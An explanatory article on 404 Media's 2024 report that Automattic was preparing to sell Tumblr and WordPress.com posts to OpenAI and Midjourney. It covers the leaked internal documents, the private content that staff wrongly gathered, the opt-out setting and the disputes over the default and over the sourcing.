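# 404 Media's 2024 report on Tumblr and WordPress.com selling user posts to OpenAI and Midjourney

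## The companies involved and the market for training data in early 2024

On 27 February 2024, Samantha Cole reported in 404 Media's *Tumblr and WordPress to Sell Users’ Data to Train AI Tools* that the blogging services Tumblr and WordPress.com were preparing to sell their users' posts to the artificial intelligence companies OpenAI and Midjourney. Automattic, the American company that owns both services, would supply the posts as training data, the text and images from which an AI model learns. Cole relied on internal documents and an unnamed source with knowledge of the deals, which she described as imminent. Chandler (2024), summarising the report for the games site Shacknews, noted that Automattic reportedly planned to let users opt out.

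Cole, Jason Koebler, Emanuel Maiberg and Joseph Cox founded 404 Media in August 2023, six months before the report, after the bankruptcy of Vice Media, which published their previous technology site, Motherboard. The four own the company. They also had their own grievance about AI, and in January 2024 they began asking readers for an email address to keep out programs that copied their articles for machine rewriting. 404 Media wrote in a follow-up article, *WordPress firehose allows AI companies to buy access to a million posts*, that Automattic's deals had "rightfully struck a specific nerve". This is a reason to keep the documents 404 Media quoted separate from its comments on them, but it gives little reason to doubt the documents.

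### Automattic's products and the posts it holds

Matt Mullenweg co-founded the WordPress software project in 2003 and set up Automattic two years later to make money from it. He was the company's chief executive in February 2024. Several of its products have similar names, but they differ in whose writing Automattic could pass to an AI company.

WordPress itself is a free program for publishing websites. The project's help page, *What's the difference between WordPress.org and WordPress.com?*, describes it as open-source software that no one person or company owns and that anyone may install on any web host. If a bakery installs it on a server rented from a local firm, the bakery's posts sit in a database on that server, and Automattic has no copy to hand over. In *Automattic faces scrutiny over AI access policy*, Giroux and Jyolsna quoted Josepha Haden Chomphosy, the WordPress project's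 executive director, as saying that the project had no part in selling user content for AI training.

WordPress.com is a hosting service that Automattic runs on a modified version of the WordPress software. Its users don't need their own servers because Automattic stores their posts in its database. Automattic could therefore give those posts to other companies, and the reported deals were about posts like these.

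Jetpack, an Automattic plugin with features such as backups and visitor statistics, links self-hosted WordPress sites to Automattic's servers. 404 Media reported that millions of sites use it and found that their posts could enter the Firehose, a feed of new posts that Automattic already sold. Automattic therefore had a technical route to posts on self-hosted sites, but it denied using that route for its AI partners. A reply on its behalf in a WordPress.org support thread said the sharing was limited to public posts hosted on WordPress.com and Tumblr.

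Large publishers can pay for WordPress VIP, another Automattic hosting service. On 28 February its head, Nick Gernert, told customers in *Your data and AI firms* (2024) that Automattic had not shared their data in any deal and never would "without explicit consent". VentureBeat, a technology news site, reprinted the assurance in *WordPress says VIP customer data won't be shared to AI firms* and disclosed that it publishes its entire site on WordPress VIP. Only Automattic's promise kept VentureBeat's articles out of the deals, whereas Automattic had no data to send from the bakery without Jetpack.

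Tumblr is a separate service for short posts, and it has no self-hosted version. David Karp launched it in 2007, Yahoo bought it for $1.1 billion in 2013, and Verizon acquired it along with Yahoo in 2017. Automattic bought it in 2019 for a reported price of less than $3 million. The site then hosted around 450 million blogs, according to Axios' *A look at Tumblr's fall as it changes hands once again* (2019). By early 2024, an illustrator who had posted drawings there since 2014 had ten years of work on servers that Automattic controlled, and the company could hand over those drawings as readily as the teacher's travel blog.

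Automattic was losing money on Tumblr. In a 2023 question-and-answer session with users, covered in Gizmodo's *Tumblr Is in the Red and Losing $30 Million Every Year*, Mullenweg said the site was spending $30 million a year more than it earned. That November, Automattic moved most of Tumblr's product and marketing staff to other parts of the company. In October 2025, in remarks reported in Slashdot's *Automattic CEO Calls Tumblr His 'Biggest Failure' So Far* (2025), Mullenweg said that Tumblr, which by then had more than 500 million blogs, still cost far more to run than it brought in. Licensing a very large archive is an obvious way to raise money from a site with very little revenue, though the link between the losses and the AI deals is an inference.

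### Why AI companies were paying for posts

OpenAI makes the language models that power ChatGPT, as well as image generators such as DALL·E. Midjourney makes an image generator, which turns a written description into a picture. Language models learn by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text, so their developers want plenty of varied writing. Image generators learn from pictures paired with words about them. Blogs supply both kinds of data. A WordPress.com site may hold years of long articles on one subject, while a typical Tumblr post might be a drawing with a caption and tags such as "#art" or "#sky", which is close to the labelled pictures an image model needs. Posts from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 are also attractive to developers because people almost certainly wrote them.

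Some platforms already had licensing deals to supply AI companies with collections of this kind, usually for money. Shutterstock (2023), a seller of stock images, announced in July of that year a six-year agreement that gave OpenAI access to its image, video and music libraries and their metadata, the descriptive information attached to each file. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the deal would improve OpenAI's image models. In return, Shutterstock received priority access to OpenAI's newest technology. Shutterstock also said it had a fund to compensate artists whose work had trained its generative tools. Unlike most bloggers, those artists had uploaded their work to sell it.

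Reddit, a network of discussion forums, was a closer parallel because its content consists of posts that users write for one another. It was about to sell shares to the public, so American law required it to file a detailed account of its business. In a confidential draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), dated 5 February 2024, Reddit reported more than one billion posts and 16 billion comments and called its data "a foundational piece" of current AI technology. It expected demand to recur because new conversations would give AI developers a reason to update their training.

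In its public filing on 22 February, Reddit disclosed that it had signed data licensing arrangements in January worth a total of $203 million, with terms of two to three years (Fortune, 2024). At least $66.4 million of that would count as revenue in 2024, according to the passage 9to5Mac quoted. That minimum equals about 8 percent of Reddit's 2023 revenue of $804 million, almost all of which came from advertising.

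A day before the filing, Reuters named Google as a customer and reported that it would pay $60 million a year for Reddit's content. 404 Media's *Reddit* repeated the figure. If Reuters was right, Google alone accounted for most of the licensing revenue that Reddit expected that year. That amount would also have covered Tumblr's annual loss twice. Reddit's price is a poor guide to what Automattic could have asked, but it had been in the news for less than a week when Cole's report appeared.

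OpenAI signed licensing agreements with Reddit and the newspaper group News Corp in May 2024, and Amazon licensed articles from the New York Times a year later. As of 2026, large publishers and platforms routinely sell content to AI companies, and some content owners have sued over unlicensed use.

### Crawling and licensing

AI companies had for years used crawlers to collect web pages without any contract. A crawler is a program that starts from a list of web addresses, requests each page much as a visitor's browser would, saves it, and follows its links to other pages. It can copy only what the site serves to it, so it misses posts that are behind a login or that their authors have already deleted.

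Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away by publishing a small text file under the name robots.txt. Two lines are enough:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names a crawler that OpenAI operates. The second asks it to stay out of the whole site, represented by the slash. Nothing in the file enforces the request, so a crawler can still get the pages if its operator ignores it. Gernert wrote to his WordPress VIP customers that a site can signal its wishes to "reputable organizations" but cannot prevent all AI crawling. A server can also block crawlers it recognises, though an operator can disguise a crawler as an ordinary browser. Neither measure affects copies made earlier.

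Under a licence, the platform supplies the data directly, so the AI company does not have to crawl the site page by page. The platform's engineers query their own database and export the posts in bulk, with each post's text, date and tags in separate fields and without the menus and advertisements that a crawler has to strip out. The export can include older posts, even those that no current page links to. The licence also gives the AI company the platform's permission, which had become more valuable after the New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles.

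Under the agreement described in Google's *An expanded partnership with Reddit*, Google gained access to Reddit's Data API, which lets other companies' computers request data directly from Reddit's. Google described the benefit as "efficient and structured access to fresher information" and said the agreement did not change its existing use of crawlable public pages for training and other purposes. Google was therefore paying for better access to a site it already crawled. In a statement quoted by 9to5Mac, Reddit also mentioned efficient access to "the vast corpus of existing content".

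Automattic defended its deals with the same comparison. As Giroux and Jyolsna summarised it, AI companies could already crawl the posts, and a deal only made them more accessible and easier to manage. That is a fair description of public posts, at least where the site has not asked crawlers to stay away or the crawlers ignore the request. It does not hold for a database, which contains much that the website never displays. A crawler cannot collect private messages by accident, because the site does not serve them to it. But the contents of an export depend on how an engineer writes the query, and if the query omits a condition, the export can include material that no stranger could have seen.

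### Posts, asks and reblogs on Tumblr

Tumblr has plenty of that kind of material. Its posts can be text, pictures, videos or links. Users can mark individual posts as private, so a blog that looks entirely public may contain hidden posts.

Tumblr users share posts by reblogging them, which places a copy on their own blog with room for a comment underneath. Other users can then reblog that copy, so one drawing may end up on thousands of blogs. If the illustrator later deletes the original, the reblogs remain under the control of the users who made them. "Deleted" can therefore mean that a post is gone from its author's blog while copies remain public elsewhere, or that the public can no longer see it anywhere but a record survives in the company's database.

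An "ask" is a message that a reader sends to a blog through a form, under a username or anonymously. It goes to the blog owner's inbox, where nobody else can read it. If the owner answers publicly, the question and answer appear together as a post. If the owner answers privately, only the person who asked sees the reply.

People use Tumblr's asks and private answers for sensitive subjects. LGBTQ users in particular have long discussed identity on the site, and many transgender users have discussed medical transition there. The option of anonymity made that feel safe. Someone who sent a stranger's blog a question about coming out in 2016, and never got an answer, had good reason to think that at most one other person had read it. The leaked list of material that Tumblr's staff had wrongly gathered for Midjourney and OpenAI includes both unanswered asks and private answers.

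## What the leaked documents say

That list comes from an internal post by Cyle Gage, a product manager at Tumblr. It is the most detailed document 404 Media quoted, and the only one that describes what Tumblr's staff had gathered. 404 Media also quoted a staff discussion about opt-outs and a draft help page for the new opt-out setting. It based its statement that the deals were imminent on other internal messages, which it did not quote.

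### Gage's list

Gage was explaining a mistake in a database query that staff had run for what he called "the initial data dump to Midjourney/OpenAI". Staff wanted Tumblr's public posts from 2014 to 2023, but the query also returned six kinds of content that Gage wrote it "should not have included". 404 Media described the excess as a huge number of posts but gave no count.

Gage set the six out as a plain list. The table below groups them by what was wrong with sharing them.

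| Problem | What the query caught | Could a stranger see it on Tumblr? |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Private posts on public blogs, unanswered asks, private answers | No |
| Withdrawn | Posts on deleted or suspended blogs | No, apart from surviving reblogs |
| Explicit | Posts that count as explicit or mature under Tumblr's newer standards | In some cases |
| Possibly not Tumblr's to license | Posts on the blogs of brands that bought advertising | Generally yes |

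The private material is the most serious part of the list, because no crawler could have collected it. The quoted passage does not give the cause of the mistake, but Gage's phrase "private posts on public blogs" suggests that the query may have checked only whether a blog was public, and so also returned the private posts on it. That guess fits with what the query left out. According to 404 Media, Gage's post made clear that the dump contained no password-protected posts or direct messages. Asks can become posts, which may be why a query for posts returned them but not direct messages.

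A query can return only records that still exist, so Tumblr was still storing posts from at least some deleted blogs. Gage's list does not mention individual posts that users had deleted from blogs they kept, so it does not show whether the query returned those too.

Tumblr itself closes suspended blogs, usually because they broke its rules, so their owners may never have wanted the posts gone. The query left out media that Tumblr had flagged as child sexual abuse material or for other violations of its guidelines, but the rest of a suspended blog could still end up in the data dump.

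Gage was less sure about the remaining two kinds. He wrote of the explicit posts, "this may not be a big deal, I don't know". Tumblr allowed pornography until December 2018, so an archive that starts in 2014 covers almost five years of it. The advertisers' blogs, such as one Apple used to run about music, might contain creative work that Tumblr had no right to pass on, and Gage did not know what the old contracts allowed. Ordinary users also post photographs and film stills that belong to other people, but his list does not include those.

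### Spittle's reply and the draft FAQ

On 23 February, four days before the report, an Automattic employee asked in a staff-only thread whether the company had "assurances" that its "existing data partners" would be told when a user opted out and would remove that user's data. Andrew Spittle, Automattic's head of AI, replied that the company would regularly give partners a list of users who had opted out since the previous one, and ask them to delete those users' content and exclude it from future training. "I believe partners will honor this," Spittle wrote, citing conversations with them so far, and added, "I don't think they gain much overall by retaining it."

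The employee had asked for assurances, but Spittle said only that Automattic would ask partners to delete the content and predicted that they would comply. If the contracts required deletion, this was an obvious place to mention it, though Spittle may have left it out of a quick reply to a colleague. Engadget's *Tumblr and WordPress posts will reportedly be used for OpenAI and Midjourney* also pointed out the weakness of relying on "asking". 404 Media asked Automattic whether it could guarantee the deletion of data from people who opted out later, but got no answer.

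Spittle's argument that partners would gain little is plausible if few people opt out, because one blog among hundreds of millions adds almost nothing to a model. The argument is weaker if many users opt out, or if those who do are mostly the artists whose drawings an image company most wants. Spittle also made no promises about models that had already been trained. Deleting a partner's copies of an illustrator's drawings would not change a model already trained on them.

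The draft help page, an FAQ section headed "What happens when you opt out?", covered two cases. For people who opted out from the start, Automattic would block crawlers by putting their site on a "disallowed list". For people who changed their minds later, it planned to inform its partners and ask them to remove the content from "past sources and future training". *Protecting User Choice* (2024), Automattic's public response to the report, contains almost the same sentence, which is good evidence that the FAQ was genuine. The timing is also good evidence, since 404 Media reported that the setting would arrive on Wednesday 28 February, and Giroux and Jyolsna described its release that day.

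Whether Automattic had already sent the data by 27 February matters for ordinary public posts as well as private ones. Tumblr's staff ran the query before the opt-out setting existed, so nobody could have used the setting to keep their posts out. If Automattic had not yet sent the file, its engineers could still remove the posts of people who objected later, but otherwise those people would be depending on a partner to agree to a request to remove their posts.

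### Compiled or sent

404 Media could not tell whether Gage was describing data that the AI companies already had or a process for cleaning the data before anyone sent it. His wording fits either reading. He referred to an "initial data dump to Midjourney/OpenAI", which suggests that more would follow, but he wrote that staff had "compiled" the data, which they could have done well before sending it.

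Gage's post also showed that engineers were listing the IDs (database numbers) of the posts that should not have been included. Automattic could use such a list to remove the posts from a file still on its own servers, or equally to tell OpenAI and Midjourney which posts to delete.

The best hint that Automattic had already shared some content is Spittle's phrase "existing partners", used after the employee had written "existing data partners". Spittle's remark about "retaining" content also implies that the partners had it, since they could not delete content they didn't have. The mention of training runs suggests that these partners were AI developers. If they were OpenAI and Midjourney, at least one of them may have held Tumblr or WordPress.com posts by 23 February.

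There are two reasons to doubt that reading. Automattic had sold access to its Firehose for years, so the employee may have had those customers in mind. Spittle was also describing a routine that had not begun. The opt-out setting was still five days from release, so "existing partners" could mean whichever companies were partners once the lists started going out. The reference to "conversations with them to this point" sounds more like companies in negotiation than long-standing customers, which fits 404 Media's description of the deals as imminent. If Automattic had not yet signed, a full delivery would have been premature, though a company might hand over a sample while it negotiates. On balance, "existing partners" makes an early transfer somewhat more likely, but it is too ambiguous to establish one.

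Some of the coverage left out the uncertainty about whether OpenAI and Midjourney had received any data. Maruccia wrote in *Tumblr and WordPress blogs will be exploited for AI model training* (TechSpot) that Tumblr had "already provided" the dump and had shared private data by mistake. Nothing that 404 Media quoted supports either statement. Robertson was more careful, writing in *Tumblr's owner is striking deals with OpenAI and Midjourney for training data* (The Verge) that it was unclear what data, if any, had reached the two companies. But Robertson also wrote that Automattic had "scraped" the data, whereas Gage described a query of Tumblr's own database.

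Later that week, in its article on the Firehose, 404 Media wrote that it still could not fully answer some questions, including whether data had been sent. It said Automattic had repeatedly ignored its detailed questions.

Gage's list also covers only Tumblr. 404 Media published nothing comparable for WordPress.com, so the leak does not show whether anyone had run a similar query there, or whether such a query had gone wrong in the same way. The documents did not specify which types of data each AI company would get from each service. OpenAI, like Midjourney, makes image generators, so it may have wanted pictures as well as text. 404 Media published no contract, price or delivery record, such as a transfer log or an email confirming receipt. Its evidence for the deals is the anonymous source and the internal messages, supported by Automattic's public acknowledgement that it was working with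 unnamed "select AI companies".

### Rumours and Gage's photographs

Rumours of a deal had been circulating on Tumblr for about a week before the report. Someone claiming to be a former employee wrote in a Tumblr post that the site was working on an agreement with Midjourney. The rumour then spread to Blind, an app where verified employees discuss their jobs anonymously. 404 Media saw a message there from an apparent Automattic employee who could not understand why colleagues were worried. The person wrote that sharing the data was "totally legal" and covered by the terms and conditions, so people should feel free to tell journalists. 404 Media asked Automattic about a Midjourney deal that week and got no reply.

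These posts are weak evidence because their writers were anonymous and may all have been repeating one leak. 404 Media did not report that any of them mentioned private posts or a finished transfer. The Blind message is a little more useful because its writer defended the deal and did not deny that it existed.

404 Media also found that Gage had been taking his own photographs off Tumblr. He wrote in a public post, which he later deleted, that he was removing all his images and would put them on his personal website. In another post, still online when the report appeared, he called that site a portfolio "that i can control end-to-end". At one point in the week of the rumours, the site carried a note that Gage did not consent to AI scraping his images. By the time of the report, he had replaced the whole site with a page reading "Cyle". He did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment.

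Gage's decision gives some indication of how he felt about the plan, but it is very weak evidence of how far the plan had got or whether the data had already gone. He knew from his job that Tumblr was preparing posts for two AI companies, and that alone could explain why he wanted his pictures elsewhere. He may also have had other reasons for building a portfolio.

### WP Tavern's criticism of the sourcing

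The next day, WP Tavern, a news site about WordPress, published the most direct challenge to the report, an article by Giroux and Jyolsna. They objected that 404 Media had quoted an internal source without providing screenshots or access to the documents. They also thought the phrase "users' data" could mislead people into imagining credit card numbers or other personally identifiable information, when the material was "content that is already publicly available".

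Matt Mullenweg, Automattic's chief executive, owned WP Tavern. According to the site's own history, he bought it in 2011, but readers did not learn who the new owner was until 2013. Plugin Vulnerabilities (2025), a security firm critical of his influence over WordPress news, reported in January that he still owned it and that the disclosure seemed to appear only on the site's About page. Giroux and Jyolsna identified Mullenweg as Automattic's founder but did not mention that he owned the site they were writing for. The article should have told readers this, although it was not simply a defence of the company, since it also brought up Tumblr's losses. Its criticisms can be checked against what 404 Media published.

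404 Media did not publish screenshots of the documents, so readers have to trust that it copied Gage's and Spittle's words accurately and left out nothing that would change their meaning. Screenshots would have been limited evidence because they are easy to fake, and they can also expose a source. In April 2025, 404 Media's *Following Layoffs, Automattic Employees Discover Leak-Catching Watermarks* described nearly invisible patterns on Automattic's internal discussion pages. Each employee's pattern was different, so the company could in theory trace a published screenshot to whoever had leaked it. It is not clear when Automattic added the patterns, so they may have played no part in 404 Media's decision not to publish screenshots in February 2024.

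A better reason to accept the quotations is that 404 Media named the people it quoted. It also asked Automattic how it had come to compile data that it should not share. Automattic could have denied doing so, but sent its general statement instead. Companies often avoid questions about internal documents, so this is not an admission, but Automattic could easily have disowned an invented quotation from its head of AI.

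The complaint about "users' data" is partly fair, because a reader who saw only the headline might have feared that the dump contained passwords, payment details or email addresses, and nothing in Gage's list suggests that it did. But someone who had sent an ask about coming out would reasonably call that message personal data.

Giroux and Jyolsna's claim that the content was already public is wrong. Unanswered asks, private answers and private posts were not publicly visible, and the owners of deleted blogs had taken them down. One paragraph earlier, Giroux and Jyolsna had reported that the collection included content Tumblr should not have gathered. Their description does fit what Automattic said it would share with its partners, which was public content only.

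## What Automattic said and what its opt-out does

Automattic published a statement, *Protecting User Choice*, within a few hours of 404 Media's report. It said it blocked the crawlers of major AI companies by default and had added settings to discourage AI crawling. It also said it was working directly with "select AI companies" whose plans fitted what its community cared about, namely "attribution, opt-outs, and control". Automattic said it would share only public content hosted on WordPress.com and Tumblr with these partners, from sites that had not opted out.

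"Blocked" is probably too strong a word. In the same statement, Automattic noted that no law required crawlers to follow such preferences, and it relied on "respectable companies" to do so. It would not have needed their cooperation if its servers had refused to send them pages.

Automattic did not name the companies or say whether it had already sent them anything. It wrote that it "will only share public content". This promise concerns future sharing and does not address the private posts that Tumblr's staff had already compiled. Automattic also did not give a price, say whether bloggers would get any of the money, or explain how an AI company would attribute one drawing among millions. According to Business Insider's *Tumblr is selling user data to train AI. Things could get weird* (2024), a company representative answered a request for comment by pointing to the public statement.

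Automattic edited the statement later that week. 404 Media reported that the new text excluded Jetpack sites from the deals, which is not among the points that Giroux and Jyolsna listed from the statement on 28 February. The edited version excludes content from sites hosted elsewhere, even if they use Jetpack or WooCommerce, Automattic's plugin for online shops. Jetpack's Twitter account gave the same assurance, so the edit looks more like a clarification than a change of plan.

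Some of the more specific answers came from employees' personal accounts. On 28 February, Brandon Kraft, a director of engineering who worked on Jetpack, replied on Mastodon to Deborah Edwards-Oñoro, a retired web designer. She reported in Lireo's *WordPress.com, AI Training, and User Control* that Kraft said the AI sharing drew on stored data and "the queries for the AI setup" left out Jetpack sites. Nobody uses Jetpack on Tumblr, so that exclusion would make no sense there. Automattic had therefore probably at least planned database queries for WordPress.com too, though the remark does not show that anyone had run them.

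Tumblr's staff account posted its own announcement, which SiliconANGLE's *Peace, not war* (2024) quoted on the day of the report. In the full text, as reblogged by the Tumblr user jv, Tumblr said it would continue to discourage AI crawlers, "save for those with which we partner", an exception missing from *Protecting User Choice*. A partner might therefore get posts both from the database and through its own crawler.

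WordPress.com announced the same exception. Edwards-Oñoro asked how it fitted with the statement beside the new setting that users' content would not go to partners, "including those that train AI models". Most likely, the exception applies to blogs that leave the setting off, and the statement describes what happens when a user turns it on.

Automattic's big publishing customers got better terms, because WordPress VIP promised to require their explicit consent, which amounts to opt-in. Gernert did not confirm that a deal existed, referring only to "any deal that Automattic may have negotiated." The technologist Ben Werdmuller argued in *Platforms are selling your work to AI vendors with impunity* that Automattic would apparently sell users' posts by default on free versions of its services but not on premium versions. That is too generous to Automattic, because its statement did not exempt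 customers on WordPress.com's ordinary paid plans.

The WordPress project's denial was about its free software, not the posts on Automattic's servers. Haden Chomphosy, who posted it in the project's Slack channel, had no say over those posts. One reader of Giroux and Jyolsna's article was wary of treating the project and Automattic as separate, because Mullenweg still sat on the board of the WordPress Foundation.

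### How "Prevent third-party sharing" works

The opt-out is a single switch that is off by default. WordPress.com users can find it in the privacy section of a site's settings, and Tumblr users can find it under "Visibility" in a blog's settings. While it is off, Automattic may share the blog's public posts with its partners.

Automattic automatically turned on the opt-out for blogs whose owners had already chosen to discourage search engines. This was a sensible guess about what those owners would want, but an illustrator who wanted clients to find her drawings on Google and objected to AI training still had to opt out herself.

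The switch covers one blog at a time, so a person with several public blogs has to turn it on for each. When it is on for a WordPress.com site, Automattic leaves the site's public content out of what it supplies to its "third-party content and research partners" and adds known AI crawlers to the site's robots.txt file, according to the support page *Privacy Settings*. Automattic can carry out the exclusion on its own, but it acknowledges on the same page that the robots.txt entry works only if the AI companies respect it.

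If Automattic already discouraged the major AI crawlers by default, it is unclear what the robots.txt entry adds. It may also discourage the crawlers of Automattic's partners, which the default lets through. The switch applies to both research companies and AI developers, and a user cannot refuse one group and allow the other.

On the first day, bloggers who read the support page carefully also seemed to have a reason not to opt out. Edwards-Oñoro noticed a warning there that opted-out posts would not appear in the WordPress.com Reader, where many people follow blogs. The warning was a mistake, and Automattic deleted it that afternoon after people asked about it.

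### What Tumblr says it does not share

Tumblr's help page lists content that the company will not share with its partners, including those that train AI models. The table compares Redact's copy of the list, from *How to opt out in AI training*, with the results of the query in Gage's post.

| Content Tumblr says it does not share | Did the leaked query return it? |
|---|---|
| Private posts | Yes |
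| Asks and submissions not publicly posted | Yes: unanswered asks and private answers |
| Posts and reblogs from deleted, suspended or deactivated blogs | Yes, from deleted and suspended blogs |
| Explicit posts, and posts and reblogs from explicit blogs | Yes, explicit posts |
| Messages, and posts and reblogs from password-protected blogs | No |
| Drafts, and posts for subscribers to Post+, Tumblr's paid feature | Gage's list does not mention them |
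| Posts and reblogs from blogs that have opted out | The setting did not exist yet |

The list covers five of the six leaked categories. It omits the advertisers' blogs, so it does not answer Gage's question about what the old contracts allowed. It mentions only "explicit" posts, while Gage's category also included mature ones. It excludes deleted blogs but does not mention posts that users deleted from blogs that still exist.

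Redact's copy of the list is undated, so Tumblr may have added to it after the leak. Either way, the list is a policy, and somebody still has to write a query that follows it. Gage treated the extra material as a mistake, which suggests Tumblr's staff already had similar rules in mind.

### One user, two blogs

Suppose the illustrator keeps a second Tumblr blog for comics. She opts out her drawings blog on 28 February 2024, the first day, and assumes the switch covers her whole account. On 28 May she discovers that it doesn't and opts out the comics blog too.

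From the day the artist opted out, Automattic should be leaving her drawings out of anything it sends to partners, which it can do without anyone else's cooperation. It also asks AI crawlers to stay away from her blog, but it cannot make them comply. The opt-out came too late to prevent any copies that AI companies had already made. If Tumblr sent the file that Gage described before the artist opted out, her drawings from 2014 to 2023 may be in it.

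Automattic could share the comics for three months. If it made a delivery in April, a partner could have received all of them. After 28 May, Automattic should leave the comics out of new deliveries, but it can only ask the partner to delete copies already delivered. Automattic said it would update partners "regularly", but not how often, and it described no way to check that they had deleted anything.

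Deleting the comics would not change a model that the partner had already trained on them. Training adjusts the numbers that make up the model and does not store the comics as separate files that could be removed, so the model might still imitate her style. The dependable remedy would be to train a new model without the comics, which Automattic did not promise.

jv told other Tumblr users that the setting did nothing except "kindly request" that OpenAI not use their data. That is roughly right about comics already delivered and about crawlers. It is wrong about later deliveries, because Automattic decides what goes into them.

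Tumblr's list excludes "posts and reblogs from blogs that have enabled" the setting, so the protection depends on which blog a copy is on. If a fan who has not opted out reblogs one of the illustrator's drawings, the drawing also sits on a blog whose public posts Automattic may share. It is unclear from the list whether her opt-out covers that copy, though Tumblr could probably make it do so, since a reblog normally credits the original blog. Opting out also keeps her reblogs of other artists' work out of the deliveries, but the original posts remain available unless those artists opt out too.

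### The dispute over the default

Critics objected most to the default, which allowed sharing unless users opted out. Curtis McHale, a web developer who ran more than 80 city websites on WordPress, wrote that a company serious about privacy would share nothing until users opted in. He expected few people to do so, since they had nothing to gain, and thought Automattic would then have to share the money with users. Edwards-Oñoro also objected to the default and noted that WordPress.com had turned off comments on its announcement. A commenter on Giroux and Jyolsna's article called opt-out "a user-hostile design choice".

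Automattic's defence was that it gave people more control than the law did. Tumblr's staff post said that very few regulations let individuals control how AI platforms used their content. It cited the European Union's proposed AI Act as an example of rules that would, and said Tumblr supported that right for users everywhere. Most of the largest American and European AI developers have since signed a voluntary EU code of practice. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) says the code commits them to follow the machine-readable preferences that websites express.

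The lack of regulation was a fair reason to offer a control over other companies' crawlers, but it does not explain why users had to opt out of having Automattic itself share their posts. AI companies could not take posts from Automattic's database without its help, so Automattic could have waited for each user's agreement, whatever the law required.

The opt-out default matters more on Tumblr than it would on a new site. The archive Gage described went back to 2014, and many people who posted in those years must have stopped visiting. They would not see a staff announcement, and some may have lost access to the email address they signed up with. Automattic can share their public posts unless they have deleted their blogs. An opt-in default would keep those posts out of the deals and leave Automattic with far less to sell.

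YouTube, by contrast, has a setting that lets AI companies other than its owner, Google, train on a creator's videos, and it is off by default. According to YouTube's *Your content & third-party training*, creators can pick companies from a list or allow all of them, and YouTube may share a video only if every rights holder has allowed the company concerned. Automattic gave users one switch for all partners and no list of them. Creators who opt in on YouTube still have little control afterwards, because YouTube warns that it "can't control what a third-party company does". YouTube also does not arrange payment, so most creators have little reason to turn the setting on.

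Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming site, chose the opposite default in August 2026. Its new setting lets Amazon train generative AI on a channel's streams, clips, chat, images and text unless the user opts out. In a livestream on the day of the announcement, chief product officer Mike Minton explained, "If this was opt-in, nobody would opt in" (Gil, 2026, *Twitch Adds Setting Letting Users Opt Out of AI Training*). He also said he did not know whether Amazon had already trained models on users' content.

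Minton's explanation is close to what McHale suspected of Automattic two years earlier. "Nobody" is an exaggeration, but a platform that expects almost everyone to decline when asked can hardly treat users' silence as agreement. Automattic never gave this reason in public, but it had a similar interest in keeping the archive large and was losing money on Tumblr.

### The shared robots.txt signal

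On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a common way for websites to refuse AI training. Until then, site owners had to name each company's crawler separately in robots.txt and keep the list up to date. Under the new proposal, two lines cover every company that takes part:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The first line names a use of the content rather than a crawler, and the second line disallows that use for the whole site. An owner can also allow training on some pages and disallow it on others, whereas Automattic's switch applies to a whole blog.

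Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the proposal and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the main body that develops internet standards. Cooper points out that anyone can submit such a draft and that it has no official standing, though the size of the four companies may make it the standard in practice. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft would start honouring the signal on 1 February 2027 and that Google planned to do so early that year. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no date. Midjourney was not part of the announcement.

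The signal does not block crawlers. A company that honours it can still copy a page for another purpose, such as search, but should not train generative AI on it. Content already in a training set stays there, as specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* notes. The signal is also another opt-out, so a site that leaves out the two lines expresses no preference through it. Many sites probably leave them out, since only about 13 percent of the 668,523 websites in one sample had robots.txt rules for AI crawlers in September 2026.

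For Tumblr and WordPress.com users, the more important limit is that an AI company can receive posts without visiting the site, where its crawler could read robots.txt. A partner that receives an export from Automattic's database would learn of a blogger's preference only if Automattic passed it on or left the posts out. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the signal as voluntary for website operators and does not mention content that OpenAI licenses. A blogger who wants to keep posts out of Automattic's direct deliveries still has to use "Prevent third-party sharing".

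## What outside records show about the data

Automattic was selling posts in bulk before anyone reported a deal with OpenAI or Midjourney. Its Firehose, which 404 Media examined in its follow-up article, carried about a million WordPress posts a day to paying customers, and Tumblr had a similar feed. In September 2023, WordPress.com edited the Firehose's public developer page to describe the feed as "intended for partners like search engines, artificial intelligence (AI) products" and market intelligence firms. The page had not mentioned AI before then, and 404 Media linked to an archived copy from 30 August.

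Automattic was openly looking for AI customers five months before the leak, which makes the reported deals more plausible without relying on an anonymous source. It is weaker evidence that customers would train models on the posts, because an "AI product" could be a chatbot that looks up new posts to answer questions, and a live feed suits that purpose well. But Automattic's list of prohibited uses, which included crime and government surveillance, did not include AI training.

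### From a blog to SocialGist and DataStreamer

When someone publishes a post on a WordPress.com blog, Automattic adds it to the Firehose in close to real time, and a copy goes to SocialGist, a company that resells online conversations to other businesses. This part of the chain is well documented because SocialGist advertised WordPress.com and Tumblr as sources, and Automattic later confirmed that SocialGist was a customer.

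SocialGist's customers used posts for market research, product development and threat intelligence (watching for security risks). In 2023 it began advertising "clean and compliant data" for training language models, with a link to its list of sources. In December it partnered with DataStreamer, another data seller, whose main clients included companies that train AI.

404 Media traced this route only as far as DataStreamer, which offered blog and news posts from SocialGist. Because SocialGist also collects from other platforms, 404 Media could not establish whether those posts included any from WordPress or Tumblr. Neither DataStreamer nor SocialGist replied to its questions, and the data was too expensive for it to buy and inspect. It did not identify any AI developer that had bought the teacher's post, or anyone else's, through this route.

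Automattic may not have known what happened to its users' posts after SocialGist resold them. A reseller can mix posts from many sources before selling them, and 404 Media noted that the original supplier often struggles to track them afterward. The outlet asked Automattic how much control it had over posts once SocialGist passed them on, but Automattic did not answer.

### Jetpack sites and the separate feed

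The Firehose also included posts from sites that Automattic didn't host. Jetpack's "enhanced distribution" feature sends a self-hosted site's new posts to Automattic for the feed. It was on by default, according to Jim Winstead, who founded the blog-tracking site blo.gs, which Automattic now owns. If the bakery's owner installed Jetpack for backups, the bakery's posts could go on sale without the owner deciding to sell them.

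Automattic's documentation described the Jetpack posts as a "separate" feed. SocialGist advertised posts from "popular WP-powered sites across the web" as well as from WordPress.com, which suggests that it bought both feeds.

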